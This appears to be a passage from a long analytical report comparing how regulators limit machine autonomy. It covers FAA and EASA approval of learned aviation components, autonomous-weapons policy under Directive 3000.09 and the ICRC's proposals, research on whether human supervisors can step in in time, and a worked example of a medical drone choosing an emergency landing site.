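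The FAA works out the details in individual projects. It agrees on requirements with the applicant in an issue paper and can later publish the results as special conditions. EASA's approach gives companies earlier notice of what it may want, but risks setting requirements for systems that nobody has yet built. The FAA's approach ties each requirement to a real product. It probably favours the first large companies to apply, which gain experience that smaller competitors can't read about until the FAA publishes something.

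With NASA, the FAA is also exploring an alternative to tracing each requirement, called Overarching Properties. For the runway system, the applicant would have to argue three things:

- Intent: engineers defined the right task for it.
- Correctness: it performs that task in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything else it learned to do causes no unacceptable harm.

The agency considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can test whether the network finds runways, but they can't easily list everything else it may have learned from the images.

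The roadmap scheduled two draft policy papers for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, which would tell applicants in general how to comply. At the 2025 panel, speakers still said FAA approval meant working through concrete examples. An FAA research report of July 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, applies Overarching Properties to an assurance level A system much like the runway example. It gives examples of the arguments and evidence an applicant could use, but concludes that the method needs further work. The roadmap projected that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical frozen systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It projected that work on systems that keep learning in flight would remain at the discovery stage for more than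 three years.

### What regulators have certified so far

Little public information exists about certified aircraft systems built with machine learning. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow certification of a level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The first candidate was a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of the runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*). These were forecasts, so they are poor evidence that either system was certified.

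Ford said that Collins had worked with the FAA for more than a year on a learned component that calculates the best cruising altitude, and had "proved it could be done", though Evans names no certificate. Collins deliberately chose a modest function that offered pilots nothing new so that it could concentrate on the approval process. The FAA's roadmap also counts the risk models in ACAS X as products of machine learning. ACAS X is a much easier case than the runway network because engineers wrote the underlying model and its penalties themselves.

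Manufacturers are waiting for a standard that EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing with its American counterpart, SAE International. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Guides with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, along with a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

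According to an August 2025 presentation by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), the draft of the first edition applied only to supervised learning in systems that do not adapt in service, and only up to assurance level C. It left out information security and human factors. Software that outlines the runway for a pilot on a clear day could qualify if a wrong outline would have no worse than major effects. A level B system might also qualify if EASA adopted its proposed safety credit and lowered the requirement by one level. A network that landed an airliner by itself, with no monitor to catch its errors, would need level A, two levels above the draft's limit.

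## Armed drones and human judgment over the use of force

Civil regulators limit autonomy mainly to stop machines from killing people by accident. An armed drone is built to kill and destroy, so a low failure rate alone can't make it acceptable. Someone also has to judge whether each attack is lawful. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but forbids attacks on civilians and on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Governments disagree about how much of the legal judgment a person can exercise before launch and how much has to wait until the weapon has found a target.

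### Flying alone and choosing a target

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, can take off, follow a route and land automatically. Its crew, who may be thousands of kilometres away, use its cameras to find and choose a target, decide whether to attack and release the weapon. Better navigation software would let the crew do less flying, but they would still decide whether to attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that works to protect victims of war, makes the same distinction. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of military vehicle. The person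 who activated the weapon therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition excludes weapons whose only autonomous functions are navigating or following a target that a person has picked.

Very simple devices can count as autonomous weapons. A landmine has no artificial intelligence and cannot move, but it explodes when something sets it off, and nobody decides at that moment whether to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

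### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out American policy and replaced a 2012 version. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Under EU drone law, by contrast, a flight is not autonomous if the remote pilot can intervene.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. The operator can select one vehicle or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model". The weapon may still track possible targets, time its shot and steer itself on the final approach. If an operator orders a drone to hit the third truck in a convoy, the drone is semi-autonomous even if it loses its radio link on the way. The same drone would be autonomous if the operator ordered it to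 find and hit any truck of that type in the next valley.

Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Some flexibility may be justified, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But without a definition, outsiders can hardly tell whether a weapon meets the standard.

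The policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not always require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in it. The phrase is also missing from the 2023 text.

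### The senior review and its exceptions

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

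Before development, they must verify, among other things, that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment;
- the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the developers have a plan for realistic tests, including possible enemy action; and
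- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

By the second review, developers need test results as well as plans, and must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, its targets, its surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

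The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" and a search for unanticipated behaviour, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate would be hard to define for a weapon, because the formula that converts faultless test hours into a failure rate assumes that failures occur at random. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools a drone will use it again, so even a thousand successful tests may be of little use in predicting how often the drone will fail afterwards.

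Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking incoming objects when time is short or many arrive at once;
- supervised weapons that attack objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels; and
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, as a radio jammer does.

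These weapons still have to meet the rest of the directive. Mines, cyber weapons and unarmed drones fall outside it altogether.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the policy had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver. Either way, the department had not applied its strictest check in the seven years since creating it.

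### New pressure on the policy in 2026

The 2023 text was apparently still the department's policy in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed an update. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command doesn't loosen the directive, but it will probably want autonomous weapons sooner, which makes the waiver more important.

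The department also disagreed with the AI company Anthropic over who sets the limit. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The department has a fair point about authority, but the directive's reviewers would still need to resolve the doubt about reliability before approving such a weapon.

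### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

Since May 2021, the ICRC has called for binding international rules that would ban outright any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that targets people directly.

The first ban clearly covers a weapon that keeps learning after launch, similar to the systems the FAA still treats as a research topic. It is less clear how much further the ban would reach. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, and does not limit this to software that changes in use. On a broad reading, the ban could cover any drone that uses a neural network to recognise tanks, even if engineers froze the network before launch.

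One reason for the ban on targeting people is that a person's legal status can change quickly. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a general target profile fixed before launch may not account for that. The ICRC would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, which remain military objects wherever they go. A house or a bridge can become a lawful target when enemy forces use it, but judging that requires knowledge of the situation.

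The ICRC would also limit the area, duration and number of a weapon's attacks, and would allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

A simple calculation suggests why these limits matter. Suppose a drone hunts for tanks, *r* civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour, the search covers *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, and the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank with probability *p*. If the drone can attack repeatedly, the expected number of mistaken attacks is:

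r × A × T × p

If a drone searched 100 square kilometres for five hours, encountered two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and had an error rate of 1 percent, it would make ten mistaken attacks on average. If the commander limited the search to four square kilometres for half an hour, the average would fall to 0.04, or one mistaken attack in every 25 missions. A cap of one attack per mission would limit the damage even if the error rate turned out far higher. Keeping the weapon away from civilians means it encounters almost no civilian vehicles, so the commander no longer has to rely on the error rate, the hardest of these numbers to establish in a war.

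The two approaches treat the same weapons quite differently:

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that flies itself but attacks only what a person selects | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Outside the proposed rules |
| Supervised gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles | Autonomous; no senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of tank | Autonomous; two reviews | Allowed within limits, if predictable and no civilians are present |
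| Drone that searches an area for armed people | Autonomous; two reviews | Banned |
| Drone whose targeting software goes on learning after launch | Autonomous; two reviews | Banned |

The ICRC notes that militaries already follow much of this. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The weakest part of the proposal may be the condition that no civilians be present. Read literally, it could stop an army from using automatic interceptors to protect a city from missiles, even though the interceptors might save many residents.

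### Accuracy and accountability

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that software does not get tired, frightened or angry, and might identify a tank more reliably than an exhausted soldier. Reliable identification is plausible for tanks and ships, which have distinctive shapes and are hard to disguise completely, but much less plausible for people, because a farmer with a shovel and a fighter with a rifle can look alike from above. The ICRC adds that hacking, false signals and deception make these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

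Whether a weapon is accurate enough also depends on what it replaces, as it does for an emergency landing system. A drone that recognises tanks may harm fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the same valley, but more than a drone whose operator looks at each vehicle before firing. A fair test would compare the tank-recognising drone with the weapon the commander would otherwise have used.

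Critics also worry that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful attack. If a drone hits a bus that its software misidentified as an army truck, the commander didn't choose the bus, and the programmer may have known nothing about the mission. A war crimes prosecutor would usually have to show more than an honest mistake.

The reply is that people remain responsible for launching the weapon. The ICRC itself holds that a human always makes the decision to attack, and the directive requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. A commander who launches a drone recklessly can therefore be held responsible. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when the commander followed every instruction and the software failed anyway, although ordinary bombs also go astray without anyone committing a crime. Limits on area and time also help, because the commander then has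 fewer outcomes to foresee.

### Dignity

The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. On this view, using a machine to kill someone because they match a profile wrongs that person, even if they are a lawful target.

One answer to the objection that a machine can't recognize its victim's humanity is that an artillery shell can't either. If machines did kill fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would mean more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle the victims might not share. Supporters of a ban can reply that whoever fires the shell has at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time. The closest existing parallel to an autonomous weapon that targets people is the anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned.

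Better evidence can't settle this disagreement, because someone who holds the dignity view would object even to a drone that had never misidentified a soldier. Most objections to autonomy in civil aviation, by contrast, weaken as a system builds up a good record. The dignity view supports a ban on weapons that target people, but gives little reason to prohibit a gun that shoots down missiles.

### Speed and jammed radio links

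The military case for autonomy is strongest when there is no time to ask a person. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, first detected 20 kilometres away, reaches a ship in 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who approved each shot separately would have less than seven seconds for each. Both the directive and the ICRC proposal allow for supervised defences that fire without separate approval for each shot.

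Supervision may achieve little at that speed, however. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the Tornado's case, the system had mistaken the aircraft for a hostile missile, and its operators had little time to discover the error. Two opposing systems could also react to each other too quickly for anyone to calm the situation. The F-16's ground-avoidance system also acts faster than a person could, but a mistaken recovery endangers mainly the aircraft's own crew. Speed is therefore a much better argument for letting machines stop incoming missiles than for letting them start attacks, since a commander can often wait before attacking.

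Jamming gives militaries another reason to want autonomy, since an operator can't approve an attack over a jammed radio link. In Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily, engineers have found ways to let a person keep choosing the target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Others carry software that keeps following a target after the operator has selected it, even if the link fails in the last seconds. Neither method always works, because cables limit range and the software still needs the operator to see the target before losing contact. Militaries that require a person to choose the target will lose some attacks to jamming, and their enemies may not follow the same rule.

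The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The Department of Defense left that provision out of the 2023 version, but the change may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to choose a new target when its link fails has an autonomous mode and would still need the senior review.

There is little firm evidence that weapons have already selected and attacked people on their own. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had selected its own target or killed anyone that way, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to order the attack. The Libyan case and similar reports from Ukraine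 are hard to verify because footage of an explosion doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target, and both makers and armies have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what a drone can do.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The ICRC (2026) considered their expert group's draft, known as the rolling text, a good basis for a binding agreement. The draft follows a "two-tier" approach, banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest.

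The convention's review conference in November 2026 could have turned that draft into treaty negotiations. Decisions require consensus, however, and the main groups wanted different things, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets.
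- The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described 98 states as supporters of a treaty in a headline, but JURIST reports that some were only open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of the account relies on delegates' reports from closed meetings. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, treaty supporters had retreated to an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate"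 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". It commits Russia and the United States to discussing a text, which they could have refused to do, but either can still block the result. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

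Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this with landmines in 1997, when most judged the convention's restrictions too weak and agreed a separate ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in the number of victims. Russia and the United States never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its signatories, but they would face the same pressure to leave if a neighbour outside it fielded the weapons they had given up.

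## The criteria regulators use, compared across the cases

Eight criteria recur across the seven cases, including how much harm a mistake would do and whether a person could stop it in time. The diplomats in Geneva and the engineers who redesigned MCAS both faced these two questions. Regulators stated some of the criteria in rules, drafts or official policy. The right-hand column of the table lists those that help to explain a decision although no rule includes them for that case.

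| Criterion | Stated in a rule, draft or policy | Inferred from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Airliners, including the 737 MAX: failure classes. European drones: ground risk class. Learned components (draft): assurance levels | China's air taxi: began with two seats |
| Who is exposed, and whether they consented | European drones: people not involved in the flight. US drones (draft): population categories. Armed drones: risks to people who are not targets | China's air taxi: passengers choose a sightseeing trip |
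| How bounded the task is | 737 MAX: one activation per event and a cap on the total. Learned components (draft): declared domain. Armed drones: time and area of the attack | Emergency systems: each has one narrow job |
| Whether anyone can verify the behaviour | European drones: more evidence at a higher SAIL. Learned components (draft): learning assurance. Armed drones: realistic tests | European open category: EASA's explanation for a ban that the regulation leaves implicit |
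| Whether a person can step in in time | Small drones in Europe and the US: the remote pilot must be able to take control. 737 MAX: the control column alone must be enough | F-16: no time to ask the pilot. One pilot in cruise: a sleeping colleague may be too slow |
| What happens if nobody does | European drones: containment. 737 MAX: MCAS shuts down if the vanes disagree. Armed drones: stop or ask for instructions | Autoland: the alternative was probably a crash. China's air taxi: a landing site minutes away |
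| Who is accountable | European drones: the operator. US drones (draft): the operations supervisor. Armed drones: whoever authorises or operates the weapon | – |
| Service record | European drones: up to 3,000 hours without a loss of control. US drones (draft): 150 test hours. One pilot in cruise: data from normal flights | Collision avoidance: trials with hidden displays came first |

Severity comes closest to a universal criterion, and consent gets the least attention. EU drone law touches on consent by protecting "uninvolved" people, who take no part in the flight or don't know its safety instructions. A pedestrian under a delivery route, for example, hasn't agreed to the flight. Air taxi passengers give some consent by buying a ticket, but they can hardly judge the risk, and EASA still holds air taxis with paying passengers to the airliner standard.

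In every case, how strictly regulators apply the other criteria also depends on what the machine would replace. A system that takes over from an unconscious pilot has to meet a far lower standard than one that would replace the second pilot of an A350.

### EASA's questions for authorities

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities gives an official list of such criteria for AI, in the form of suggested questions for regulators to ask companies before discussing how to approve a system. The questions aren't binding, and EASA wrote that it did not expect other regions to copy its model unchanged.

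Several questions match the table closely, covering the boundaries of the operational domain, the risk the system introduces, how engineers chose and labelled the data, and whether the evidence includes abnormal conditions and rare cases. EASA also wants regulators to ask what the system should not be used for. That question would have been useful for Autoland, because a conscious crew left it switched on.

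None of the eight criteria covers what expertise, documents and test evidence the regulator itself needs, or what it can review directly. Even a regulator with excellent criteria can apply them to an outdated description of the machine. These questions mattered in the 737 MAX case, where the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known how much further MCAS could move the tail.

EASA asked whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations", a question many rules omit. It did not ask about consent or about what the system would replace.

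### Whether a person can really step in

The most common condition in these cases is probably that a human must be able to intervene, but a large body of research gives reason to doubt that this works. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that a designer who tries to remove the unreliable human operator still leaves that person the tasks nobody knew how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and the operator now gets less practice at them.

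Bainbridge drew most of the examples from industrial plants. Operators there might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Manual skill also fades without use, and when a person is needed, something has usually gone wrong, so the task takes more skill than normal. The first people to supervise an automated plant may cope because they used to run it by hand, which their successors have never done.

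Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring an operator to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested monitoring under more realistic conditions. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator and counted how often each made the required callout as the aircraft descended to an assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made them all. They made 42 percent of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82 percent when they were free. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, pilots reported thoughts unrelated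 to the flight 36 percent of the time.

Performance did not decline over time. This does not necessarily contradict the half-hour limit, because the flights averaged only 16.5 minutes and other duties kept interrupting the pilots. A missed callout is also unlikely to cause an accident on its own, since an airliner has altitude alarms and a second pilot. In UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, Casner still called watching over a working computer "incredibly trying, if not impossible" to do well.

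Long waits also appear to slow people's reactions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people reacted more slowly after longer waits. The experiment was small, and its waits were very short compared with those on a night flight over the Atlantic. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links the wider problem of supervising automation to complacency as well as fading attention, which would make a reliable system harder to supervise than an unreliable one.

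These results matter for how much credit regulators give to human supervision. SORA, for instance, credits ground observation with reducing risk by roughly a factor of ten, which is accurate only if the observer prevents about nine in ten of the harms that would otherwise occur. The 747 pilots caught three in four of the events they knew were coming, which corresponds to a factor of four. Calling out altitudes differs from watching a field for walkers, but four seems a more cautious starting assumption than ten.

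### How long taking over takes

Cars provide the most data on takeover time, because some can drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle and then call on the driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the overall average time was 2.72 seconds and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

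A system designed for the average takeover time would give many drivers too little time, because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with a median of 2.3 seconds and a spread (σ) of 0.6. The mean is then about 2.75 seconds, but about one driver in ten needs more than 5 seconds and one in a hundred needs more than 9. A human backup that is too late one time in a hundred is a weak defence by aviation's standards.

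Liang and colleagues found that results improve when a warning leaves drivers some time to spare but get worse when it comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

In practice, takeover warnings can be far too short. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another gave 0.47 seconds. The average driver would need about five times as long. Both cars let the driver intervene, so both would have met a rule that required only that.

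Takeover time also ends at the driver's first deliberate movement, before the danger is over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers concluded that in some situations the car should stop by itself without asking the driver to take over.

### Approving what the machine suggests

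Some limits require a person to approve each decision in advance. The person then does not have to react in time, but may still approve too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

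When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The study used made-up suggestions, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. They do show that expertise reduces over-reliance without removing it. An operator who approves targets that software has selected for an armed drone could be in a similar position, with less time and poorer images.

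### What alerts and training can do

Human supervision can still be useful, because designers can address the causes of many of these failures. An early alert is the clearest example. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* reports a simulator experiment in which some drivers got a request to watch the road before the request to take over. Among drivers who didn't get the early request, 18 to 26 percent took control before looking at the road, compared with fewer than 2.6 percent of those who did.

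Training can also help with surprise. Pilots who were more severely startled in a simulator also processed information more slowly, according to *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), by Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, concludes that less predictable practice helps pilots apply their training to unexpected situations in flight. Such training need not take long. For a related Delft thesis, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, 21 airline pilots each practised flying for half an hour, one group with varied and unpredictable practice and the other with predictable practice.

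Warnings about the machine itself have a more modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people sorted images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its mistakes less than those told it was right 80 percent of the time, though the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in the third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it. The task was easy enough to do unaided, so the AI offered little benefit.

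Bainbridge accepted alarms and simulator practice as partial remedies, and observed that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. The FAA's draft drone rule, by contrast, would require a flight coordinator to have only five hours of recent experience. That could be enough if the coordinator's main job is to order a landing, but it would be far too little for someone expected to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

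Bainbridge's advice for very fast failures was stricter. The response must be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. The redesigned MCAS roughly follows this advice because it shuts itself off and leaves the crew an aircraft they can control. A regulator can test such a fallback more directly than it can test whether a person is ready to take over after six uneventful hours.

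### When oversight becomes an excuse

A requirement that people can't meet may do more harm than having no requirement. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found that people are largely unable to provide the required oversight. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

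Green proposed that institutions should oversee algorithms instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Green's demand for evidence transfers to aviation more easily than the demand for public approval. Aviation already does some of each. Congress told the FAA to validate manufacturers' assumptions about pilots, and thousands of people commented on the draft drone rule. But the public does not get to approve each certificate, and letting it do so could be unwise. The evidence can run to thousands of technical pages, some of them commercially secret, and a vote might reflect fear of an unfamiliar machine more than the risk it poses.

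### Why a single scale of autonomy is a poor basis for permission

A single autonomy level may not be enough to set a limit for a machine, because designers can automate each of its functions to a different degree. A widely used scale from 1978, co-created by Thomas Sheridan, had ten steps from full human control to full computer control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is more detailed. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

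The standard collision-avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, assesses the threat and chooses a manoeuvre, which the pilot then flies. The roles are almost reversed for a drone on a preset route, because a person chooses the path beforehand and the drone follows it. Both might rank near the middle of a single scale of autonomy, but no single limit would address the risks of both. The collision-avoidance system can endanger people by giving bad advice, whereas the drone may fly into a crane that was put up after its route was planned.

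MCAS performed all four functions, although few people would have called it an advanced autonomous system. Regulators corrected it by requiring it to use a second angle-of-attack vane and limiting how far it could move the stabilizer, and assigning it a different overall level would not have fixed the problem.

Scales give engineers and regulators a common vocabulary, and EASA avoids the worst mistake by setting the assurance level separately. The four-part model also has limits, since Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of types and levels of automation may describe operators in complex systems poorly. The model is more useful for finding the right questions than for predicting how people will behave.

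### A medical drone that chooses where to land in an emergency

Suppose a drone carries donated blood between two hospitals, over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. It normally follows a preset route. If a motor fails, it has about 40 seconds of power left, and it uses cameras and a neural network to find an empty place to land by parachute. One person supervises ten of these drones.

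Under EU law, the flight would not count as autonomous as long as the supervisor could redirect the drone, even though the machine makes the most dangerous decision of the trip. Separating the four functions gives a regulator more to work with:

| Function | What the drone does | Possible failure | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Films the ground in visible light and infrared | Warm tarmac hides a person's body heat | Daylight only, and both cameras must agree |
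| Analysis | Marks flat areas that look empty | Mistakes a playground for a yard | A stored map rules out schools and roads |
| Decision | Picks the best site within range | Somebody is about to walk into it | The supervisor can reject the site |
| Action | Flies there and releases the parachute | Wind carries it off the site | Conventional software and a maximum wind speed |

The next question is whether choosing a site beats simply opening the parachute. Suppose that the drone has to abandon a flight once every 1,000 hours, that it can strike anyone within 50 square metres, that nine in ten people are indoors, and that the parachute makes a strike a tenth as deadly. If it came down at random, it would strike 0.015 people per descent on average:

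0.003 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.015

If the drone makes one descent per 1,000 flight hours, the network lands it on someone in 3 of every 200 descents, and one strike in ten is deadly, there would be 1.5 deaths per million flight hours. That is above SORA's target of fewer than one. If the network landed the drone on someone in only 1 of every 200 descents, the rate would be 0.5, which meets the target.

The company could test this claim without landing the drone. About 600 trials with no dangerous choice would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the network makes such a choice less than once in 200 times. The trials would have to cover many different places, seasons and times of day. Flat, open ground also attracts people, so a network that missed football players at dusk could do worse than choosing at random.

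The supervisor adds less safety than the design suggests. Someone watching ten drones might have ten seconds to compare a suggested site with the camera picture, and the radiologists' results suggest that many people would accept the suggestion. The radio link may have failed along with the motor. A careful regulator would therefore require the drone to meet the target without the supervisor, and treat any bad site the supervisor rejects as extra protection.

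Two regulators could accept all these numbers and still decide differently. One might allow the drone to land only at sites that staff had surveyed beforehand, such as fenced yards and flat roofs. Conventional software, which engineers can check thoroughly, could choose from the list of sites. But the company would have to keep every flight within 40 seconds of a site, and might lose some routes. The other regulator might approve the network with a map check, because the network works along the whole route and can detect a market stall that appeared after the survey. The choice depends on whether the regulator prefers a predictable system with gaps in coverage or a more flexible one that nobody can fully explain.

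Regulators might also disagree about whether to count the patients a delivery saves. SORA's targets count deaths among people outside the operation but don't offset them with the lives saved when blood arrives in time. A regulator in a mountain region where the trip by road takes two hours could argue that this leaves out the reason for flying. A regulator in a city with good ambulances could answer that pedestrians never agreed to bear a risk to benefit someone else, although any of them might need the blood one day.

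More evidence could narrow the first disagreement, but it would not settle how much risk a pedestrian should bear for a patient's sake. The company could fly with surveyed sites for a year while recording which sites the network would have chosen, and both regulators could compare the results.

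## Whether the same limits can be applied to general-purpose AI agents

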